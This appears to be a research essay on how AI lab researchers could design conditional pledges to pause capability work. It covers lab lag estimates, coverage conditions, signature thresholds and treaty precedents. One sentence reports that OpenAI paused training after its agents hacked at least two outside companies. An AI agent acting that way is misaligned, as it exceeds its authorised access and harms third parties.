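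Suppose three labs, A, B and C, are about equally advanced, and most researchers at each would like all three to pause. A researcher at Lab A considers stopping work, but she expects B and C to continue. The next powerful system would then arrive just as soon, from a lab she trusts less than her own, so she keeps working. Researchers at B and C reason the same way about their rivals, and all three labs continue at full speed.

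Each researcher reasons correctly from what she expects the others to do. Even if she thought the three labs equally careful, she would see no point in stopping alone. If she believes her own lab is the most responsible, which cannot be true of all three, stopping also looks harmful to her.

A coverage condition changes what she can expect of the others, since nobody stops unless people at all three labs do. Nobody has to change their mind about which lab is best, so the condition could work even among staff who disagree as much as the commenter behind the 90% proposal described. It does nothing to persuade people who want their own lab to win for its own sake, or who want powerful AI sooner.

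Some signers of the July letter reason this way. thezvi quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and concluded that the labs must coordinate to survive.

### What an uncovered lab does to a stoppage

Suppose staff at all the covered labs stop capability work completely for K months. One uncovered lab's best model is about as good as the covered labs' best was L months ago. The lab keeps working, and each month it makes as much progress as the leading labs usually make in r months.

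After t months the uncovered lab has made up rt months of its lag. It draws level when rt = L, which is after L/r months. Until then the frontier, meaning the most capable AI anyone has, stands still. The frontier therefore stands still for

**the smaller of K and L/r months**

If rK is greater than L, the uncovered lab overtakes the others and is rK − L months ahead when they return.

If a lab outside the pledge is 4 months behind and works at the normal pace (L = 4, r = 1), it is still 1 month behind after a 3-month stoppage. In a 12-month stoppage, it catches up after 4 months and ends 8 months ahead.

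The longer stoppage also delays AI by only 4 months, because the frontier still moves forward 8 months instead of 12. Once an uncovered lab has overtaken the others, the total delay is L + (1 − r)K, which at r = 1 equals L however long the stoppage lasts. The signers' last eight months without work would add no further delay and would let a lab that many of them trust less take the lead.

A pledge therefore needs to cover any lab for which L is less than rK. If several labs are uncovered, the one with the smallest L/r determines how long the frontier stands still, so adding the others to the pledge doesn't extend that time unless that lab joins too.

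The formula assumes that the covered labs stop completely, which is unlikely. If 300 of a lab's 1,000 researchers stop and its research slows by 30%, an uncovered lab working at its normal pace gains only 0.3 months on it each month, so closing a 4-month lag would take about 13 months. But a 3-month stoppage of that size would delay the frontier by less than a month. A partial stoppage gives rivals less chance to catch up mainly because it slows research less.

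The formula also treats every month of progress as equal. If AI systems greatly speed up AI research, a lab 8 months ahead might pull further away, and staff would have more reason to fear being overtaken.

### How far behind the other labs are

In May 2026, a commenter on *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* made a similar calculation using the Epoch Capabilities Index, the research group Epoch AI's combined score from many tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led with 160 points. Among the labs the commenter called untrustworthy, Meta had 155 with a month-old model and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had 154 with a three-month-old one.

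The commenter assumed the leaders were gaining 13.6 points a year, close to Epoch AI's own figure of 14. At that rate, gaps of 5 and 6 points equal about 4 and 5 months, or less if Meta and xAI had kept improving since their last releases. The commenter estimated the lag at 2 to 5 months and concluded that a year-long pause would need people from xAI. The proposal's author agreed that the second-tier labs were not far behind and pointed out that the draft already listed Meta and xAI.

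xAI has since nearly closed the gap. On 12 August its Grok 4.6 scored level with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model then about five weeks old, on an index kept by Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm. Only Anthropic's models scored higher. xAI, now part of SpaceX, was thus about a month behind OpenAI on that measure.

Meta was further behind. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) rated Meta's July model level with GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released about four months earlier.

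Estimates for the Chinese labs vary more. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, found DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind in April. Epoch AI puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which outscored Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models in one test of building web pages. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American AI leaders and officials had until then taken comfort in estimates of a lag of 6 to 12 months.

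In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) argues that the headline went too far. Kimi K3 was only about 1.5 months behind on Artificial Analysis' index, which leans heavily on short coding tasks and agent work, but about 5 months behind on Epoch's broader index. The choice of index matters to someone drafting a pledge. If Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, works at its normal pace during a 6-month stoppage, it ends 4.5 months ahead on the first estimate and less than 1 month ahead on the second.

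The lag also varies by ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a simulated attack on a company network in which Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. In a test of 41 software flaws, the leading models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. People who want a stoppage because they fear AI hacking may have more time than the general scores imply.

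### How fast an uncovered lab would go

According to scaling01, Moonshot has gained 13.8 points a year on Epoch's index and Z.AI, another Chinese lab, has gained 16.2. Epoch AI puts the frontier as a whole at 14 points a year, so r is about 1 for Moonshot and 1.2 for Z.AI. But scaling01 has Anthropic gaining 25 points a year, and against that pace r is about 0.6 for both Chinese labs.

Limits on computing power could lower these figures. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions in July because demand for Kimi K3 strained its capacity, according to Semafor's *Demand for Chinese AI strains compute* (2026). A US rule of 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation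 crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Twice the time between releases suggests an r of about one half, but this estimate is rough because each release could be a bigger step. Labs can also find ways around a shortage. Z.AI says a new design lets its latest model match others about three times its size.

The stoppage itself would affect r. Chinese labs learn partly by distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers), and American labs' better defences against it have already helped to delay Z.AI's next flagship model. If the covered labs stopped, an uncovered lab that had caught up with them would have no stronger model to copy and would probably slow down. But it might hire some of the people who had stopped work and win customers who wanted newer models.

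The table applies the formula to each lab as if it were the only one the pledge didn't cover. The lags are rough, and each is the most recent estimate above for that lab. The pace of 1 is an assumption for every lab except Moonshot, where it is close to the past trend.

| Uncovered lab | Lag (L) | Pace (r) | Longest the frontier stands still | After a 3-month stoppage | After a 12-month stoppage |
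|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 1 month (August) | 1 | 1 month | 2 months ahead | 11 months ahead |
| Meta | 4 months (July) | 1 | 4 months | 1 month behind | 8 months ahead |
| Moonshot | 5 months (July) | 1 | 5 months | 2 months behind | 7 months ahead |
| Moonshot without overseas chips | 5 months (July) | 0.5 | 10 months | 3.5 months behind | 1 month ahead |
| DeepSeek | 8 months (April) | 1 | 8 months | 5 months behind | 4 months ahead |

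On these figures, a 3-month pledge that covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also has to cover xAI, but does not have to cover Meta or the Chinese labs. A 12-month pledge has to cover all of these labs.

xAI may be the hardest of the American labs to bring in. thezvi called it the one conspicuous absence from the July letter. At most 18 of the 1,134 people on the first day's list of *Pacing the Frontier* could have worked there, although signing cost very little.

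### Chinese staff

According to the May proposal, staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek might be unable to sign. They could face closer government scrutiny than Western staff and penalties beyond losing a job, and collective action of this kind has fewer precedents in China.

In the payoff formula, the exposure cost (e) could be far higher for employees in China than for Americans. A website that holds real names and proof of employment is already risky for someone in San Francisco who might lose her shares. For someone in Hangzhou, even a small chance of a leak could be a reason not to sign, and paying a bonus or hiding names until the trigger would do little to change that.

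It is also hard to decide which Chinese labs a pledge should name. Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026) describes three leading American labs and "a rotating cast of dozens" in China. Moonshot was not on Gul's list in May, and two months later it had the strongest Chinese model. Some Chinese labs also publish their models' weights, the files that let anyone run a model on their own computers and build on it, so no pledge could cover everyone able to do so. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within two weeks. Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

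A pledge without Chinese researchers seems worth having for a short stoppage. On the table's figures, Moonshot would need 5 to 10 months to catch up, so the American labs would still be ahead after three. scaling01 forecasts that around 23 December Moonshot will match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic revealed on 7 April. If every American lab had stopped on 7 April, the frontier would have stood still for over eight months, compared with only about five if they had stopped when Moonshot released Kimi K3. The same pledge can therefore hold much longer if it triggers just after a big release from a covered lab than just after one from a lab outside the pledge.

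For a year-long stoppage, the answer depends on American chip policy, which signers do not control. The calculations may not persuade people anyway. Axios notes that fear of ceding the lead to China is widespread among American labs and policymakers, and Kimi K3 showed that a reassuring estimate of that lead can go out of date in a day. A researcher who remembers that may want a margin of several months before she signs.

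An agreement between governments could cover Chinese labs without their staff signing a pledge. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks an agreement to slow down could start with just the United States and China. Western staff might then see a short stoppage as a way to press for such an agreement. If so, the stoppage would only have to last until the Chinese labs caught up or governments began to talk.

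### The case for one lab acting alone

Under the lag formula, a stoppage at one lab achieves almost nothing directly. According to scaling01, OpenAI and Anthropic were on nearly the same path in July. If only Anthropic's staff stopped work, the frontier would barely pause, and after three months Anthropic would be about three months behind. The case for acting alone therefore depends on how it would affect governments, the public and other labs.

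A shutdown at even one leading lab could have a large effect. Some campaigners argue that if such a company closed and said its product might kill everyone, politicians would find it hard to ignore, and rivals would see that restraint was possible. Sceptics reply that the public would see the statement as an excuse from a company that was losing money, and that only OpenAI or Anthropic is well known enough for its shutdown to matter.

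The first objection is weaker against staff than against a company, because hundreds of researchers who gave up pay and shares while their employer urged them to come back would not seem to be covering for a bad business. Coxon alarmed the public by resigning alone. Several hundred people might have more influence on a government than he did, but no lab's staff have tried it, so nobody knows whether they would.

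Falling behind for a while may also hurt a lab less than its staff fear. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) described new xAI and Meta models whose mix of performance and price would have been hard to imagine from either company a year earlier. A lab that lost three months could perhaps recover too. However, xAI and Meta have owners willing to spend enormous sums, and their researchers were trying to catch up the whole time.

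Insisting on full coverage can also be an excuse for never stopping. If 150 people at DeepSeek will never sign, researchers elsewhere could join a pledge that requires them to, feel that they had done their part, and run no risk of having to stop. If the pledge lasts three months and DeepSeek is eight months behind, DeepSeek couldn't catch up in that time unless it worked at nearly three times the normal pace, so fear of being overtaken is no reason to include it. Those who still insist might distrust the estimates, or think it unfair that only Americans should give up pay. They should be able to say which, because better measurements could settle the first concern but not the second.

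The objection is weaker for xAI. When a rival is only a month behind, staff who refuse to stop for a year without it are not making excuses. They could still agree to a shorter stoppage, or accept that a year-long one would work by drawing attention rather than by delaying AI.

### What company leaders have offered

Several leaders have said they might slow down if others did. Axios reports that on 4 June Anthropic became the first leading lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Dario Amodei signed the July letter, and OpenAI endorsed it, saying that the world may at some point need to pace AI development. Sam Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that he had discussed the need for this with the White House and thought it was "in everyone's interest".

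These statements partly support a coverage condition, because lab leaders share the worry that keeps their researchers at work, and managers facing a stoppage at one lab would repeat it. Fortune adds that the companies would need a way to verify a slowdown and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

But they are much weaker promises than even the May draft. None of them specifies which rivals would have to slow down, for how long, or what proof would be enough. Safety campaigners have asked companies to commit more firmly, by promising to take a step once they have assurance that all the other leading labs will take it, and to explain what would count as assurance. "We may have to pace" gives a researcher no reason to expect that OpenAI would stop if Anthropic's staff did.

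The leaders of the labs that lagged in the spring were the least encouraging. In August, when xAI was back near the front, Musk predicted that its next model would "exceed all current models", and Mark Zuckerberg published a manifesto promising "superintelligence for everyone". By September, though, subscribers had sued companies including SpaceXAI, but not Meta, over their leaders' public support for slowing down.

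Altman has also said that OpenAI had to pause its own model training after its agents hacked at least two outside companies in July. OpenAI did not wait for Anthropic or xAI to do the same. The pause was a response to a failure at OpenAI and is weak evidence about a three-month halt, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that no lab can ever stop by itself. If staff at one lab did stop, journalists would probably ask the leaders of the others whether they had meant what they said about slowing down together. If those leaders refused, researchers at their labs would at least learn how seriously to take their employers' offers.

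## How can a condition covering several labs be written so that it can be met?

A condition that names every rival lab gives signers the best assurance that no competitor will use the stoppage to get ahead. But staff at any one of those labs can then keep the pledge from taking effect by not signing. Drafters can give up some of that assurance to make the condition more likely to be met.

### Four forms of the condition

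Suppose a pledge is meant to cover five labs. The coverage condition could take any of these forms:

- Every named lab: at least 100 signers at each of the five.
- Any k of n labs: at least 100 signers at each of any three of the five.
- A share of the frontier: at least 100 signers at each of several labs that together hold two thirds of the five labs' computing power.
- A total with a minimum at each: at least 1,000 signers altogether, and at least 30 at each of the five.

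The May 2026 proposal uses the "every named lab" form, with seven labs. It resembles Tabarrok's dike, which is built only if the whole town agrees, with labs in place of townspeople. No lab can gain by staying out, because nobody stops work unless that lab joins.

If a pledge takes effect once its threshold is met at any three of five labs, signers don't know in advance which three those will be. An Anthropic researcher who would stop only if OpenAI's staff did could find that the pledge had been triggered by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Drafters could avoid this by requiring one lab by name, as in "OpenAI and any two of the others".

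Drafters who want to require a share of the frontier need a weight for each lab, and scores on capability tests make poor weights. In May the best models from OpenAI, Meta and xAI all scored between 154 and 160 on Epoch AI's index. With these scores as weights, each lab would hold about a third of the total, and a pledge requiring 60% could take effect without xAI. But xAI was then at most about five months behind and would have caught up during a stoppage longer than that.

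Computing power is easier to add up, since a lab with twice as many chips can run roughly twice as many experiments. But labs rent chips from other companies, and Google also uses its own chips for search and cloud customers, so outsiders can only estimate how much computing power each lab uses to develop new models.

A lab's lag may be a better test than its share for deciding which labs a condition should cover. A three-month pledge could require 100 signers at every lab whose best model was less than three months behind the leader on a stated date. The list of labs would then depend on the length of the stoppage, and would include a lab that caught up unexpectedly, as Moonshot did in July. Drafters would have to specify in advance which index measures the lag, because two respectable indexes put Moonshot 1.5 and 5 months behind in the same month.

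Setting a combined total with a minimum for each lab makes the condition easier to meet at the labs with the fewest willing staff. The minimum must still be large enough to affect a lab's work, since 30 people leaving a lab of 3,000 would barely slow it down.

### The chance of meeting each form

Suppose each of the five labs has a 60% chance of reaching its threshold, independently of the others. The chance that all five reach it is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The chance that at least four do is about 34%, and the chance that at least three do is about 68%.

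The labs' outcomes are unlikely to be independent, because the same news reaches all of them. In the table's middle column, there is a 50% chance of an event, such as a serious AI accident, that makes staff everywhere more willing to sign. Each lab has a 90% chance of reaching its threshold if the event happens and 30% if it doesn't, so its overall chance is still 60%. In the last column, either all five labs reach their thresholds or none does. The row for computing power uses made-up shares of 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%.

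| Condition | Labs independent | Labs partly move together | Labs always move together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five labs | 8% | 30% | 60% |
| Any four | 34% | 47% | 60% |
| Labs with two thirds of the computing power | 41% | 50% | 60% |
| One required lab and any two others | 49% | 50% | 60% |
| Any three | 68% | 58% | 60% |

The choice between requiring any three of five labs and requiring all five matters most when the labs are independent. If they always succeed or fail together, a drafter gains nothing by accepting three instead of five. An "any three" condition is also slightly less likely to be met than with independent labs, because a bad climate for signing affects every lab at once.

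If the labs are independent and any three are enough, about 28% of the cases that meet the condition do not include a given lab, such as OpenAI. Requiring OpenAI by name therefore lowers the chance of the condition being met from 68% to 49%.

The chance of meeting a condition that sets both a total and a minimum at each lab depends on how the signers are spread across the labs, so the 60% figure alone doesn't determine it. Suppose that lowering the minimum from 100 signers to 30 raises each lab's chance of reaching it from 60% to 90%. If the five labs' outcomes are independent, the chance that all five reach the minimum rises from 8% to 59%, though the pledge would still need to reach its total.

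### The least willing lab

Real labs would not all have the same chance of reaching their thresholds. If four labs each have an 80% chance and the fifth has 5%, and their outcomes are independent, all five reach their thresholds 2% of the time. Even with the strongest possible correlation between labs, that figure cannot exceed 5%. A condition that requires at least four of the five, whichever they are, would be met 43% of the time if the outcomes are independent.

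The same limit appears in *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026), which models groups that decide by consensus. A proposal passes unless a member vetoes it, and each member vetoes any demand above a certain size. The group can therefore adopt only what its most reluctant member will let pass, even if nobody else objects. A proposer facing a veto can reduce the demand until that member gives way. Pledge drafters could similarly lower the threshold or shorten the stoppage to suit the least willing lab, but they would then be asking less of everyone.

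A pledge is harder to pass than a consensus decision because an employee's silence counts as refusal, while a consensus group can pass a proposal that some members dislike if they keep quiet. Even consensus groups have trouble agreeing to new commitments. In a sample of 366 papers submitted to the Antarctic Treaty countries since 1991, van Elteren and Kleshnina found that 80% of proposals to revise existing arrangements passed at the first meeting, compared with 38% of proposals for new ones.

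Each extra lab also requires more confidence from signers. If the labs' outcomes are independent, a researcher who wants at least an even chance that all the other labs will reach their thresholds needs to think each one is 84% likely to do so if there are four others, and 89% likely if there are six.

### How a visible tally could make labs move together

Under the "every named lab" form, a signature is useful only if all the other labs reach their thresholds. Let π be the chance that they do, and let q and Q refer to the count at the signer's own lab, leaving B, c and e as they were in the payoff formula. Her gain from signing becomes

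**π·(q·B − Q·c) − e**

If each of the four other labs has a 60% chance of reaching its threshold, π is about 0.13. If the part in brackets is worth $100,000 to her, signing is worth about $13,000 before exposure costs, and she will refuse if she puts e at $20,000. If a public tally shows that the other four labs have already reached their thresholds, π rises to nearly 1 and she signs. Colleagues in the same position also sign, so the other labs' success makes the last lab more likely to reach its own threshold.

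A tally can also discourage people. If one lab has three signers after two months, researchers elsewhere will put π close to zero, and those who would be harmed at all by exposure will have a reason to withdraw, so the labs would fail together. A tally therefore makes success at all five labs more likely only if it does not lower each lab's chance too much, and the drafters cannot know that beforehand. They could wait to publish figures until several labs had a respectable number of signers, but employees would then have no figures to guide them during the first weeks.

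Some lab staff already think about signing this way. In a public comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, expected coordination to become possible once people in China, the United States and the various labs saw that the rest agreed with them.

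When any three of the five labs are enough, a tally could instead discourage the last two from joining. Once three have reached their thresholds, nobody at the other two can help to trigger the pledge, and their employers would gain on the labs that stopped. If the drafters want every lab to take part, the condition should require it.

Hiding the labs' names, as the May proposal does, causes little trouble when every lab must reach the same number. But signers can't check a condition based on computing power without knowing which labs have reached their thresholds. Instead of naming the labs, a referee could publish one figure, such as "labs holding 48% of the computing power have reached their thresholds". That figure might still reveal which labs they were if each lab's share of the computing power were public.

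### Testing the forms on real signatures

Support for the July letter was uneven across the labs, even though the letter asked for much less than a pledge would. Only 62 people from Meta were on the first day's list, so a pledge that needed at least 100 people from each of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta would fail even if everyone on that list pledged.

The largest threshold that these signatures could meet depends on how many labs have to reach it.

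| Labs that must reach N | Largest N the July signatures would meet | Lab that sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 533 | Anthropic |
| 2 | 330 | OpenAI |
| 3 | 191 | Google |
| 4 | 62 | Meta |
| 5 | At most 18, and probably about 6 | Probably Thinking Machines |

Only 18 signers came from all other employers, so adding any fifth lab caps N at 18. The true cap is lower because those 18 were spread across several employers, with about six at Thinking Machines, three at Inherent, and one at each of six other organizations. That leaves at most three for xAI, the most important lab to add for a three-month stoppage. An "every named lab" condition that included xAI could therefore not have had an N above 3.

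Later signatures probably didn't change this much. If Meta's share of the list stayed the same, Meta had about 71 signatures when the total passed 1,300.

A condition requiring 100 signers at each of any three of the four labs would have been met. So would one requiring 1,000 in total and at least 50 at each lab, since the four had 1,116 signers. But nearly half of the signers worked at Anthropic, and Meta's 62 were at most about 2% of its AI group. Meta would meet the 50-person minimum while its work went on almost as before, which is what staff at the other three labs wanted the condition to prevent.

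Fewer people would sign a pledge than signed the letter. If one in five of the letter's signers at each lab pledged, the counts would be about 107, 66, 38 and 12. The "any three" condition could then be met only with a threshold of 38 or less, and "all four" only with 12 or less. The proportion of signers who would pledge probably differs between labs, and nobody has measured it.

A more demanding statement drew far fewer names. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely and the public supported it. The institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) lists six current staff at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI among the signers, and none at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba. The chief executive of the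 Chinese lab Z.AI also signed. On these figures, a condition covering the seven labs in the May proposal would fail even if it required only one person per lab. Public sentiment has changed a lot since then, but the ranking of the labs has changed less.

These counts probably understate what an organized pledge could get from the weaker labs, because neither statement required a particular number of signatures from Meta or xAI. Organizers who knew that Meta was 38 signatures short would spend their time there. They could also ask Meta's signers to approach colleagues, though each approach would risk alerting a manager.

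### What treaties have done

Treaties are the nearest tested precedent. Most environmental treaties enter into force, and so bind their members, only once enough countries have joined, much as a pledge takes effect once its condition is met. Diplomats have tried several of the forms above, with very different results.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, applies the "every named lab" form to countries. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996. According to the treaty's own organization, CTBTO (2024), it enters into force 180 days after all 44 states listed in an annex have ratified it. These states took part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors at the time.

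Thirty years later, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) is still not in force. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reported in September that 179 countries had ratified it, but that nine of the 44 whose ratification is required had not. *History of the Treaty*, a page by the UN's disarmament office, lists the nine as China, North Korea, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The number of required states that have ratified fell from 36, the figure in the US Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's fact sheet *Status of CTBT Signatures and Ratification* (2012), to 35 when Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

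Even if each of the 44 states that must ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty had been 95% likely to do so, independently of the others, all 44 would have ratified only about 10% of the time. Most of the nine whose ratification is still missing also have nuclear weapons, and so have the most to lose from a ban on testing them. A pledge conditional on every lab would similarly depend on the staff who least want to stop.

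India objected to the treaty's rule for entry into force, which it called unprecedented in multilateral practice. The rule made India's ratification a condition for everybody else, even though India had not agreed to the text. Staff at a lab that a pledge named without consulting them might resent it for the same reason. The treaty also cannot take effect if a required country refuses to ratify. If it is not in force after three years, the countries that have ratified can hold a conference to decide how to speed up ratification, and they have held more than a dozen.

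The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty may have done some good even though it has not entered into force. Countries have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. Earlier moratoriums explain part of that decline, and governments can hold back from testing while they wait for others to ratify. An untriggered pledge would not restrain its signers in this way, because they would carry on with their capability work as before.

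The two main climate treaties each required a minimum number of countries and a minimum share of emissions. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in December 1997, needed ratification by 55 countries, including enough industrialized ones to account for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. It had its 55th country by May 2002 but didn't meet the emissions requirement until November 2004. The United States, with 36% of those emissions, had rejected the treaty in 2001. Without Russia, which had 17%, the other countries could reach only 47%. In May 2004 the European Union backed Russia's bid to join the World Trade Organization, and Russia ratified Kyoto that autumn. The treaty came into force in February 2005, about seven years after its adoption.

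The Kyoto Protocol's emissions threshold could still be met after the United States, the largest emitter, withdrew. If the treaty had instead required ratification by a list of named countries that included the United States, it could not have taken effect. But without the United States, the threshold could not be met unless Russia ratified. A lab pledge based on computing power could have the same problem. Suppose five labs hold 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the computing power, and the pledge takes effect once staff have joined at labs holding two thirds of it. If the largest lab stays out, the other four hold 70%, so the pledge can still take effect, but only if staff at all four join.

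The Paris Agreement of December 2015 also needed 55 parties and 55% of emissions, but it counted global emissions. UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Sails Past Another Milestone* (2016) reported that 31 governments joined on 21 September 2016, bringing the total to 60 parties with 47.76% of emissions. The UN climate secretariat kept a public tracker, so every government could see that only the emissions share was still too low. On 5 October ten more governments, including France, Germany and Canada, brought the total to 74 parties and 58.82%, according to IISD (2016), a research institute that follows UN negotiations. The agreement came into force the next month, less than 11 months after its adoption.

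The tracker resembles the tally a pledge might have, and governments seem to watch one another. The Mershon Center's *The Power of One Country to Influence Treaty Ratification* (2019) announced a study of how countries follow one another in ratifying agreements. But Paris was also an easier promise than Kyoto because each country set its own target. The July letter, which asked little of signers, also gathered signatures quickly.

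The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer needed fewer countries but a larger share. *Article 16*, on the UN Environment Programme's website, set a start date of 1 January 1989, provided that at least 11 states or regional blocs with two thirds of estimated 1986 world consumption of those chemicals had joined. If they joined too late, the protocol would start 90 days after they met the condition. States signed it in September 1987, and it came into force on the planned date.

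| Agreement | What had to happen | Time until in force |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | 44 named states ratify | Not in force after 30 years |
| Kyoto, 1997 | 55 parties, with 55% of industrialized countries' 1990 emissions | About 7 years |
| Paris, 2015 | 55 parties, with 55% of global emissions | Under 11 months |
| Montreal, 1987 | 11 parties, with two thirds of 1986 consumption | About 15 months |

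Four treaties on three subjects can't show that the wording caused the difference. The nuclear powers might have stayed out of a test ban under any rule, and a ban without them would have achieved less. But a condition that allows no substitutes for unwilling countries has been the hardest to meet.

A pledge could easily copy two features of the Montreal Protocol. The protocol measured countries' shares of consumption in a fixed past year, so nobody could alter the weights by changing their consumption later. It also set a start date, so countries knew when they would have to act if the condition was met in time. A pledge might start on 1 March if enough labs have reached their thresholds by 1 February. Signers would then have a month to prepare, but the labs could also use that month to prepare or to dismiss people.

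The Montreal Protocol's terms also became stricter after it took effect. The International Trade Centre's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* records five amendments. Pledge organizers might likewise start with three labs and a short stoppage, then ask signers to agree to a wider version. However, signers who had just lost a month's pay might be less willing the second time.

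### Research on minimum participation

Economists call these clauses minimum participation rules. The political science paper *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) classifies them as provision-point mechanisms, the all-or-nothing funding schemes that include assurance contracts. Economists have mainly asked why countries would agree to such a rule when they could gain by leaving the work to others.

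In *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003) model treaty-making as a three-stage game. Countries first set the minimum number of members, then decide whether to sign, and finally choose their policies. In equilibrium, only some countries join and the minimum is binding, meaning that the treaty would fail if any member left, so each has a reason to stay. Countries that don't plan to join can still favour the minimum because it holds together a group whose work benefits them too.

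Researchers at an AI lab might support an "any three of five" pledge while expecting their own lab to be one of the two that carried on. Organizers who ask staff which form of pledge they prefer should also ask whether they would sign it, because approval from people who intend to stay out doesn't show whether the pledge could take effect.

In *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries*, Weikard, Wangler and Freytag (2014) modeled countries that differ from one another. They found that requiring every country to take part would be efficient, but that in some equilibria the countries choose a rule that lets at least one of them free ride. This can happen when a country has bargaining power over how the rule is written. Similarly, staff at a lab whose support the organizers badly wanted could press for a condition that could be met without their participation.

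Exempting one lab would harm the other labs more than exempting one country from a climate treaty harms the other countries. A country that keeps polluting reduces the benefit of everyone else's cuts, but most of the benefit remains. A lab that keeps working can overtake the ones that stopped, and after that, extending the stoppage does not delay AI development any further. Full participation is therefore more valuable among labs, although it is no easier to get.

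These results are about simplified games, and there is less evidence on actual behaviour. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) reports laboratory experiments with minimum participation rules. It notes that almost all environmental treaties use such a rule, although little is known about how well these rules promote cooperation.

### How labs differ from states

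Drafters of a pledge can't count on a small, well-known and stable list of labs, as Moonshot's sudden rise showed. The list of states, by contrast, has fewer than 200 entries and hardly changes from one decade to the next. A fixed list of labs could be out of date before the pledge had filled, so drafters who name labs would need a short deadline.

States also last longer than employees stay in a job. A ratification usually survives a change of government, though a state can revoke it, as Russia did with the test ban treaty. The Kyoto Protocol could take seven years to gain its last big member because the earlier ones were still there. Over the same period, most of the people who had signed at a fast-growing lab might leave.

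Governments ratify treaties in public and deposit the documents with an official, often the UN Secretary-General, so nobody disputes the count. A pledge by lab employees needs a private referee trusted by staff at all the rival labs. Its signers may lose their jobs if the referee is careless, whereas a government that ratifies early risks only criticism at home.

The most serious difference is that employees who sign a pledge don't control their lab's computing power. When Germany joined the Paris Agreement, all its emissions counted towards the 55%, and its government had the power to reduce them. When 100 people at Google sign a pledge, the rest of Google's staff can go on using its computing power. In July the letter's signers were about 12% of the staff at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and at most 2% at Google DeepMind. If they had all stopped work, a condition based on computing power would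 have counted all of the three labs' computing power as covered, although an average of about 6% of staff across the labs had stopped.

A drafter who weights labs by computing power could multiply each lab's weight by the share of its research staff who have signed. A lab with 30% of the computing power and a fifth of its researchers signed up would add 6 points to the total. The total would roughly measure how much work would stop, and a lab with a handful of signers could neither block the pledge nor count for much towards the total. However, signers would need to trust a calculation that few of them could check. The total also would not show an Anthropic researcher whether OpenAI's staff were among those stopping, so the pledge would still need a minimum level of participation at any lab whose absence would make signers refuse to take part.

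## What goes wrong when the threshold is too high or too low, and how can it be set?

Suppose a pledge at a lab with 1,000 researchers sets its threshold too high, at 600 signatures, and closes with 300. Nobody stops work, and 300 people have risked discovery for nothing. If the threshold is instead too low, at 60, and the pledge reaches it, 60 people give up three months' pay while the lab carries on with 94% of its researchers.

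### When the threshold is too high

A pledge that never takes effect still puts its signers at risk. If each of the 300 has a 5% chance of being found out, the employer will identify about 15 of them. The organizers lose goodwill, since a colleague who signed and waited six months may not sign another pledge. A company spokesperson can also say that 700 of 1,000 researchers declined to sign, even if many of the 700 never saw the pledge.

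*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* defends such pledges on the grounds that the tally is a signal in itself and that a failed pledge would strengthen the case for regulation. The first argument gets weaker as the threshold rises. A signature is evidence of willingness to sacrifice only if the signer thinks she might have to, so 300 signatures on a pledge that needed 320 are much stronger evidence than 300 on a pledge that needed 90% of the staff at seven labs. For the tally to be a convincing signal, the drafter has to pick a threshold that signers believe they could reach.

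A low tally is ambiguous, which weakens the argument about regulation. Organizers could reduce the ambiguity by asking people why they didn't sign and publishing the answers next to the count.

### When the threshold is too low

Signers lose much more when the threshold is too low than when it is too high, because they actually stop work. The lab may dismiss them and can give their projects to colleagues. They are also likely to be the lab's most cautious staff, since people willing to act in a small group tend to be the most worried.

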